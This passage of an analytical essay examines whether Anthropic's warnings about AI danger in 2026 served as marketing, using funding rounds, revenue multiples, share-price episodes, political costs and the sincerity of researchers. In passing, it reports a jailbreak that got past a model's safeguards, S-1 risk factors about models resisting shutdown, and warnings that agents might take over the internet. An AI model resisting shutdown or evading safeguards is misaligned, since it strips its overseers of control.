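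Meyboom could have made a stronger case from the events of April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and warned that the model was too dangerous for general release. Eight days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported several offers valuing the company at about $800 billion or more. This time investors' valuation had jumped shortly after a warning, and the warning also demonstrated what the product could do.

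Sales had jumped too. The Decoder reported that run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, was $14 billion in February and close to $45 billion by 8 May. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it was roughly $32 billion in mid-April. An $800 billion valuation would then have been about 25 times run-rate revenue, compared with the 27 times investors paid in February. Mythos may have made investors more eager, but they were not offering more for each dollar of sales than before.

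Anthropic also resisted those offers. At around the same time, Google committed an initial $10 billion and Amazon $5 billion at the old valuation of $350 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Both companies supply chips and data centres that Anthropic needs, and their terms may have reflected earlier agreements. Still, they invested at a much lower valuation than others were offering that month.

The May warnings fit the theory less well than Mythos does. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported still higher offers on 29 April, five days before Clark published his forecast and eight days before Axios brought it to a wider audience. Meyboom's figure of nearly $1 trillion matches Tanna's summary of the Financial Times report, but Bloomberg had reported offers near that price more than a week before the Financial Times did.

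The round closed on 28 May, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The valuation before the new money was $900 billion, roughly what investors were offering in April. The amount raised did not grow after Clark's forecast either. The $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier, and the remaining $50 billion matches the upper figure in the Financial Times report of 8 May. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had held the round back until deals for computing power were in place, which is a more specific explanation for the date than a publicity campaign.

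Meyboom's remaining financial evidence is the October 2025 share sale in which OpenAI staff made $6.6 billion. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Wall Street Journal reporting republished as The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. The Decoder explains that OpenAI had tripled that limit from $10 million because investors asked it to. But the sale came three months before Amodei's essay, and Meyboom does not name an earlier warning that might have made the buyers so keen.

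### Paying for sales or for the future

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in fourteen months. Dividing the valuation at each fundraising by run-rate revenue at the time shows how much of the rise sales can explain. When this ratio, called the revenue multiple, is high, investors are paying mostly for growth they expect later.

| Date | Raised by Anthropic | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
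|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $105 billion | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

The September figures come from Anthropic (2025). The November row is the company's initial public offering (IPO), in which it sold shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar promises of shares, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Valuations in private rounds usually count such promises, so the higher figure is the fairer comparison. The lower figure would reduce the multiple to 14.

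Between September and November, run-rate revenue grew about sixteenfold while the multiple halved, which accounts for the eightfold rise in value. Investors paid less for each dollar of sales at every step. One would expect them to pay more if the warnings had persuaded them that AI would be far more lucrative than current sales suggested.

Run-rate revenue can make a fast-growing company look bigger than it is. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for that year was $4.58 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, which took the figure from the prospectus. Anthropic's later results show that it did not exaggerate its May run rate of $47 billion, which works out at $3.9 billion a month. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, so the second quarter brought in about $11.5 billion, or $3.8 billion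 a month.

However, the falling multiple does not show that the warnings had no effect on Anthropic's valuation. Multiples usually fall as companies grow, because doubling $81 billion of sales is much harder than doubling $5 billion. Without the warnings, Anthropic's multiple might have fallen further. If it had dropped to 15 by November instead of 19, the company would have been worth about $1.2 trillion, and the warnings would account for the other $300 billion. The figures in the table cannot exclude this possibility, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

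The warnings may also have caused some of the sales. Merchant argued in 2023 that frightened executives buy AI so that they don't fall behind their competitors. The number of Anthropic's business customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by the end of September 2026. Fear may explain why some of them signed up better than it explains why they kept paying. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026, revenue from customers who pay by usage rose by $24.2 billion from a year earlier, while subscription revenue rose by $6.5 billion. Companies that pay by usage can cut their bills whenever their programmers find the tool useless.

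### How surprising is a gap of seventeen days?

The 17-day gap between the warning and the funding announcement could be a coincidence, given how often Anthropic warns about AI. If it issued warnings at random, once every 30 days on average, the probability that a 17-day period contained no warning would be e^(−17/30), or about 57%. Any given funding announcement would therefore have a 43% chance of coming within 17 days after a warning, even if the two were unrelated. With a warning every two weeks on average, the chance would be 70%.

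Those rates are assumptions, but Anthropic's record for 2026 allows a rough count. Its most prominent warnings up to the end of November were:

- Amodei's essay on 26 January
- the Mythos Preview announcement on 7 April
- Clark's forecast and the Institute's agenda on 4 and 7 May
- the Institute's report on recursive self-improvement in early June
- Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September
- Clark's revised forecast in October
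- Amodei's remarks on the day the shares were listed, 19 November

The 17-day periods after these warnings cover a little over a third of the days from January to November. Adding the Institute's launch in March and a September report on criminal and military misuse of Claude raises the share to about 40%, and a full list of interviews and posts would probably raise it further. A funding announcement on a randomly chosen day would therefore have had at least a one-in-three chance of falling in one of these periods and looking like Meyboom's juxtaposition.

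Seventeen days is also just the gap between the essay and the announcement, not a limit Meyboom chose in advance. The May round closed exactly three weeks after the Institute's agenda, so it would fall outside a 17-day limit, but "three weeks later" would have sounded just as damning in an article. If any gap of up to a month counts as suspicious, almost every funding round will look suspicious for a company that issues a warning once a month.

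### What the investors said they were buying

The qualities investors praise in press releases are informative, even though the releases are also advertisements and no investor would admit to buying out of fear. In February, Philippe Laffont of Coatue cited Anthropic's focus on coding and on AI systems for large companies. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, which co-led the May round, cited adoption by demanding organisations. eWeek, drawing on the Financial Times, reported similar reasons in its account of the January negotiations: sales to businesses, the popularity of the coding assistant Claude Code, and a leadership team that seemed stable.

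Investors do mention safety. In September 2025 Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, which led that round, said the investment reflected belief in the values of Anthropic's leaders and their ability to shape "the future of responsible AI". GIC (2026) listed a focus on safety among the reasons for Anthropic's strong position, along with cloud partnerships and useful products. These remarks support the "competitive moat" part of Meyboom's argument, that a reputation for responsibility is worth money, but they do not show that investors found the danger itself attractive.

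Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the IPO, made the statement closest to The New Republic's "investor's dream". He expects a vast amount of value to go to "whoever is at the frontier" and thinks Anthropic is arguably the most likely to stay there. Someone with that view would take a forecast like Clark's as good news. But an investor can reach the same view by watching sales triple in three months, and Singlehurst did not mention the warnings.

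Neil Mehta, managing partner of Greenoaks, which also led the May round, gave a reason that Meyboom had overlooked. He praised researchers who work with unusual clarity because they believe "this is the most important work they will ever do". This supports the idea that alarming forecasts help a lab recruit. On Mehta's account, investors value the belief's effect on employees, even if they don't share it themselves.

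Some investors had a good commercial reason to invest, whether or not they believed Anthropic's warnings. Alongside the IPO, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Several of them sell Anthropic chips or cloud services, so part of their money will probably come back to them as orders. When Microsoft invested in November 2025, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

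If warnings attract capital, companies that warn less should struggle to raise as much. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026 at a valuation above $230 billion, according to Fintool's automated article *Anthropic Nears $350 Billion Valuation in $10 Billion Mega-Round* (2026). It then merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which sold about $75 billion of shares in its June IPO. Investors were plainly willing to fund AI companies that had not made caution their brand. But Musk is also well known for warning of AI catastrophe, and people who bought SpaceX shares were also investing in a rocket business. Meta would be a cleaner case, since its executives seldom talk about extinction, but it pays for AI largely out of advertising profits, so there is no comparable funding round to examine.

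OpenAI, which also warns about AI, raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In May Anthropic overtook it in both valuation and reported revenue, as O'Brien (2026) noted in *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*. There are too few AI companies, and too many differences between them, to isolate the effect of the warnings, but of these two, the company with higher reported revenue also has the higher valuation.

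### What share prices could reveal

Since 19 November, Anthropic's shares have had a price that changes all day, which allows a better test of the benefit claim. Economists would use an event study, in which a researcher lists the company's warnings before looking at any prices, then measures how far the shares moved on each date beyond what the wider market would predict. If the shares rise by 3% on a day when similar shares rise by 1%, the unexplained part is 2 percentage points. An average over many warnings could be much stronger evidence than any single movement.

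The researcher would need to separate the kinds of warning. A forecast that AI will soon do the work of a research laboratory should raise the price if Meyboom is right, but a warning that models may disobey their owners, or a call for strict regulation, could easily lower it. The warning must also be new to investors, because the price will already reflect what they knew before.

No study of how Anthropic's shares respond to its warnings seems to exist, and a convincing one is years away. The shares have been extremely volatile. If they typically move by 8% a day for unrelated reasons, it would take about 64 warnings for an average effect of 2% to be twice its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty). At one warning a month, that is more than five years. An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could show professional investors the same accounts for an imaginary AI company,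 add a warning from its chief executive to half of the copies, and ask what they would pay for the shares.

So far the evidence consists only of single episodes. The largest came before the IPO. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and called on AI companies to slow down. AI shares fell around the world when markets opened on Monday, The Straits Times reported in *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. The Philadelphia index of chip companies fell 6%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2%.

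The fall is the opposite of what one would expect if talk of catastrophe simply excited investors. But Amodei had asked for slower development as well as describing a danger, and Musk and Altman had agreed with him. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. The analysts quoted in the report worried mostly about who would pay for the data centres if demand grew more slowly. Anthropic had not yet gone public, so the fall shows the warning's effect on its suppliers and rivals, not on Anthropic.

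Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" and as cover for slowing growth. He was right that growth was slowing. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, its revenue rose by about 140% from the first quarter to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third. But 47% in three months is still fast growth, and any attempt to hide the slowdown would have ended on 2 November, when Anthropic published its third-quarter results.

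The first two weeks of trading show how easily one can find a pattern in share prices. On the day of the listing, Amodei warned about misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, and the shares closed at $97, 17% above the offer price. The next day Anthropic announced that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. By 25 November the shares had fallen to $82.80, according to The Korea Daily's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei — Defends AI Safety Amid Stock Slump* (2026). The order of these events doesn't establish that the warning caused the gain or that the proof caused the loss of about $250 billion. A general fall in AI shares that week more plausibly explains at least part of the loss.

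On 30 November the shares rose 15.9% amid news that Amodei had delayed training Anthropic's next model from November to January to improve safety and security. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market report, listed the delay as bad news. It listed two pieces of good news: a higher revenue estimate and Anthropic's addition to a group of widely followed share indexes, which obliges some funds to buy the stock. The report therefore doesn't support the view, which a supporter of Meyboom's argument might take, that investors were rewarding a display of caution.

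The episode that best supports Meyboom's argument came three days later. Anthropic had published research on possible attacks on two widely used encryption methods, and had joined seven other companies in urging organisations to adopt safer ones. On 3 December, Anthropic's shares closed at $119.68, up 7% on the day, after reaching a record of $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* reported that Wall Street analysts saw a commercial angle in the research. As with Mythos, worried customers might pay for the ability behind the warning.

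Even here, the gain in Anthropic's shares had other possible causes. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* pointed out that the shares had been rising for several days, and J.P. Morgan expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq-100 index, which would bring in more buyers. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which sell protection against attackers, each gained about 13% that day, nearly twice as much as Anthropic, which had published the research.

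## What have the warnings cost Anthropic?

A company that believed none of its warnings would still issue them if they only brought in money. Warnings that also drive away customers or political allies are better evidence that its leaders mean what they say. Economists call a statement or act a "costly signal" if observers can learn something from it because an insincere person would lose too much by doing the same.

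Suppose a sincere lab and an insincere lab are considering the same public warning, which would bring either of them $100 million of extra business. The insincere lab cares only about money, while the sincere lab fears the danger and would give up $300 million to have people hear about it. If the warning will cost $50 million in lost contracts, both labs gain by issuing it, so an observer cannot tell which kind of lab is talking. If it will cost $200 million, the insincere lab keeps quiet because it would lose $100 million overall. The sincere lab still speaks because the warning is worth $400 million to it, including the extra business, so anyone who hears the warning knows that the lab is sincere.

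For a loss to be evidence that a warning was sincere, it has to be larger than the gain from the warning, and the lab has to expect it. A $200 million loss that the lab didn't foresee couldn't have affected its decision to speak. The loss doesn't have to be certain, though. A 10% chance of losing $2 billion should deter an insincere lab about as much as a certain loss of $200 million. The warning must also have caused the loss. Anthropic has had a lot of trouble with the American government since 2025, but little of it came from forecasts about AI.

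### Enemies in the White House

Anthropic had drawn criticism from the Trump administration well before Meyboom's article. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*, which summarises a September 2025 Wall Street Journal profile, reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, counted Anthropic among the "AI doomers" who were slowing progress with regulation. He also accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules that would favour it. Anthropic's warnings, or at least the policies it drew from them, contributed to his hostility. But Sacks had other complaints, such as Anthropic's hiring of three officials from the Biden administration, and Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election.

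In October 2025, Anthropic and the White House argued in public over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Amodei replied that he preferred a single federal standard, but Anthropic continued to support California's efforts while it waited for one. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) described Anthropic as under pressure to do damage control. Any damage to sales was hard to see, since Amodei wrote in the same reply that run-rate revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

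The episode matters mostly because it came three months before Amodei published his long essay on the dangers of AI. When he published it, he knew from experience that Anthropic's positions on safety made enemies in the government. He had reason to expect their hostility to hurt the company, though he could not have known how much.

The hostility has varied. Stanciuc (2026) recalled in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Trump attacked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel" in September 2026. The two men had a private dinner the same month, before Trump's summit of AI executives, according to Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*.

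### The quarrel with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon (officially the Department of War) then designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier it regards as a threat to national security. The department had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic refused because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

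The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. On 25 September, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

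Anthropic has told investors that it may lose a material amount of revenue because of the dispute, but has not said how much. According to a Reuters report in Mint on the company's prospectus, contracts with government agencies account for less than 1% of annual revenue. One percent would be $46 million for 2025, or $350 million for the twelve months to September 2026, when revenue was about $35 billion.

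These figures probably understate the loss. Many agencies had already left when Anthropic published the percentage, and military spending on AI would presumably have grown. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Private companies may also hesitate to buy from a supplier the government calls a security risk. Anthropic warned that some might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

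The loss, whatever its size, came from Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon everything it asked for, not from its forecasts. Anthropic could have agreed or refused regardless of what it predicted about an intelligence explosion. The refusal is consistent with Amodei's stated fear that people will use AI to seize power, and it suggests that Anthropic will give up some money for a principle. It is much weaker evidence of whether Clark believes his forecast for 2028.

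### Three days of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on general release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The department later lifted the restrictions.

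The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly described one to the administration, which then worried that China might get access to the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

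Anthropic's warnings may have made officials more nervous. In April it had announced that Mythos Preview could break into every major operating system, so news that someone had got past the safeguards on a newer model was bound to cause alarm. But British government testers had independently confirmed much of that ability, and American officials might have reacted to Amazon's report the same way if Anthropic had said nothing.

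The order, which Bloomberg called unprecedented, is also poor evidence about Anthropic's motive for publicising the dangers of Mythos Preview in April, because the company is unlikely to have expected a worldwide shutdown.

Anthropic has not published a figure for the lost sales. They were probably modest, since customers had barely started using Fable 5 and could still use Claude Opus 4.8. But revenue growth slowed in the following quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition, and did not mention the export order as a cause.

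### Regulators and voters

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, is also investigating Anthropic. Its inquiry covers the whole AI industry, so Anthropic would presumably face it even if it had never warned about AI risks. The company can probably afford the legal fees, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

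Public hostility could cost Anthropic more. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that by August, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on campaign advertisements against data centres. Nearly 8% of video advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier. Anthropic listed this opposition as a business risk in its prospectus because regulators might respond with new requirements or charges. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade. If opposition raised the price of that capacity by 1%, Anthropic would pay nearly $5 billion more, though existing contracts may protect it from some of the increase.

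Most of the anger is about land, water, electricity bills and jobs. Anthropic's predictions about unemployment may have added to the worry about jobs, but people resent higher electricity bills whether or not they have heard of recursive self-improvement.

Some politicians seem to take the larger warnings literally. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan, called for a pause in training AI models, and Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have backed legislation to pause their development. A pause would prevent Anthropic from building its next product. The warnings have also made the company enemies on the right. In November, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) accused it of using "relentless, sci-fi warnings" to sell Washington on tighter rules.

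### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic described many of these problems to investors in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing became public on 26 October. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, according to an Associated Press article carried by KSAT. In SpaceX's earlier filing, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%.

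The risks include models that resist shutdown and accidents so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover them. Anthropic also acknowledged concerns, including among its own staff, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The company then told investors that its views could hurt its business. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes its fear of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" over its positions on AI safety. According to EconoTimes, this could include investigations, new licensing requirements, worse treatment in government procurement and immigration measures against staff. In passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic added that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny, and that the rules it supports, and expects to keep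 supporting, could slow its growth.

The length of the list is weak evidence of candour. Shareholders can sue a company whose registration statement leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to include too much. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic also had a particular reason to mention extinction, because a disappointed shareholder suing over its omission could have quoted the company's own researchers in court. Coxon and Hubinger had spoken publicly about the danger in September, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would deal with it.

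The filing's wording does not fit the sales-pitch account very well either. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought it was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. If talk of catastrophe excites investors, it is odd to tone it down in a document that helps to sell them shares. Still, the founders' letter in the filing says that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", which presents power and danger together, much as Meyboom described.

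The passage about political backlash is more informative, because someone who saw the warnings purely as advertising would not expect Anthropic to list them as a liability. Lawyers would probably have insisted on some such passage after the events of February and June, and SpaceX also told investors that poor relations with the government could hurt it. But SpaceX was worried about losing a customer, while Anthropic was worried about being punished for its opinions. The filing shows that Anthropic knew by October, at the latest, that its public positions could damage its business. Its later warnings are therefore better evidence of sincerity than if it had thought they carried no risk.

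### Could the warnings still have paid?

A strategy can cost a company money and still be profitable. A shop that spends $1 million on advertising and earns an extra $3 million has made a good investment, but the expense doesn't prove that the owner is sincere. If the warnings raised Anthropic's value by 1% at the time of its public offering, they were worth about $15 billion to its shareholders, more than 40 times the most that government contracts could have brought in over the previous year.

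Nobody knows whether the warnings raised Anthropic's value. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because the company has a legal duty to balance their interests against humanity's. The possible costs are just as uncertain. Anthropic took in a little over $180 million a day in the third quarter. If a future order removed models that earned a quarter of this, it would lose about $320 million in revenue a week.

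A lab that wanted only to look powerful and responsible could have achieved the same commercial effect by advertising its models' abilities, publishing its safety tests and supporting whatever rules the White House preferred. Anthropic did more than this required. It argued with the administration about state laws, and it gave money to a political group while calling for governments to have the power to block dangerous models.

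The calls for a slowdown are the hardest warnings to explain as advertising. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported. Amodei made a similar appeal in September, two months before the shares went on sale. At the May valuation of $965 billion, a 1% fall would have cost shareholders nearly $10 billion.

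Lansing argues that Amodei could not have denied Coxon's concerns in September, because a draft of the prospectus already confirmed them. That explains why he did not contradict Coxon, but he could have said nothing about slowing down. Meyboom might answer that a company especially wants to impress investors in the months before a share sale. A prediction that AI agents could take over the internet might impress them, but slower progress would make them wait longer for the products they are paying for. Still, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic will not slow down on its own, so an investor who doubted that its rivals would ever agree to do so had little to fear from the request.

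## Do the people who issue the warnings believe them?

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, to critics who treat the warnings as a corporate scheme. He describes three versions of the charge. The companies want to make their products look powerful, to draw attention away from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use, or, in the most popular version, to achieve regulatory capture, with rules that leave AI to a few well-connected firms. He calls all three "clearly false" and argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that experts outside the companies worry just as much, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

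His evidence about motive is better than anything the critics have offered, though he overstates it in several places.

### Before there were shares to sell

On 27 October 2013 Amodei took part in a conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. The transcript is 62 pages long. Alexander points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then and that Amodei did not yet work in technology. Amodei had no obvious commercial reason to join the discussion.

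By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit and had no shares to sell. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far included only him and another researcher, Paul Christiano. He worried about an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and he hoped that the organisations building AI would cooperate. He made much the same appeal in September 2026, when he called for a slowdown.

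Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of events inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to executives that AI labs could form a coalition and eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" This is an old memory from someone Amodei had hired. If it is accurate, though, an executive focused on fundraising saw no use for the safety plan.

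Alexander goes too far when he says that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" in those years. The passages he quotes from 2017 contain no date and no probability of catastrophe. Amodei clearly feared a race before he made his fortune. But the claims most likely to interest an investor, such as that powerful AI could be a year or two away, are recent, and a conversation from 2013 can't show whether he believes them.

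Clark's record is less useful because it can't show that he was worried about AI before the industry paid him. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) prints a lecture he gave on 17 October to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told them that he had started out two decades earlier as a journalist covering data centres, had become obsessed with AI through that work, and had left for OpenAI in 2016. Ever since, he said, he had tried to convince the world that AI might one day alter national security, change the economy and perhaps learn to build itself. By his account, then, he began making this case when he joined the industry, about five years before Anthropic existed. Sceptics can check many of his old statements in the newsletter's 477 issues.

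Neither man seems to have answered the marketing charge at any length. Clark came closest in May, when he told Axios that the aim was to tell the whole story. When he spoke in October about his own culpability, he was talking about his part in building AI and said little about why he warns people about it.

Sam Altman's record shows that fear and ambition can go together. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That June he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that some "great companies" would emerge before then.

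### Experts outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, are Alexander's best-known independent experts. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but that can't be right about Hinton, who Alexander also reports quit a job at Google in 2023 to spend his time warning people. Still, his resignation suggests he wasn't trying to promote Google's products. LeCun says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people who dismiss the danger can have a commercial interest too.

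For a broader picture, Alexander relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

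In the survey's main question about catastrophe, researchers gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines could also give a high number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10% in 2024, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that in the 2023 round, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% with small changes in the question's wording.

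Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. On the extreme assumption that nobody who ignored the invitation would have given 10% or more, the worried share would fall from about half to about one in twenty. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group worked hard to limit this kind of bias. It also mentions a larger survey with a response rate of only 4%, which shows that the problem is common but does not solve it. The low response rate matters less for the question of sincerity, because even under the extreme assumption, more than 700 published researchers, most of them academics by Alexander's description, share a fear that critics attribute to salesmanship.

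Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents put the chance of doom at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field has no consensus. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI's ability to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The survey also can't support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. That would require comparing the two groups, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier labs, because their employers now publish less at the venues it used.

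Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did compare the two groups in a smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers about explosive growth. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Clark's forecast for 2028 is about one ability, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but most academics evidently also expected slower progress than he did.

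So in 2024 and 2025, outside experts gave more support to the frightening part of Anthropic's message than to the part investors would like best. Since then, some observers who used to be sceptical have partly changed their minds, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2024 survey, 34% preferred a slower pace and just as many preferred a faster one. The two surveys questioned different people, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

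### People who left and people who stayed

Former employees know what their colleagues say in private. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although, according to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

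However, Christiano is a poor example of an outsider. Alexander lists him among people who left, but Mother Jones identifies him as a current member of OpenAI's board. It also says he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, the evaluation group whose measurements Clark used in his May forecast. None of this makes Christiano insincere, and he says he speaks in a personal capacity. But when a few dozen people have worked together, read each other's essays and in some cases married each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

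Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic drew attention in September, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in the thread announcing his departure, most of which appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He said that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press and express their fear in private. If that is true, it counts against the view that the warnings are hype, because a company exaggerating a danger for effect would sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon also told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of "crunch time" and the "endgame", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

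His finances also suggest that he is sincere. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees own none of their shares until they have stayed for six. If he had waited until early November, he would have owned some when the company went public on the 19th. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which might gain from excitement about AI. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, which would be unlikely to raise OpenAI's valuation.

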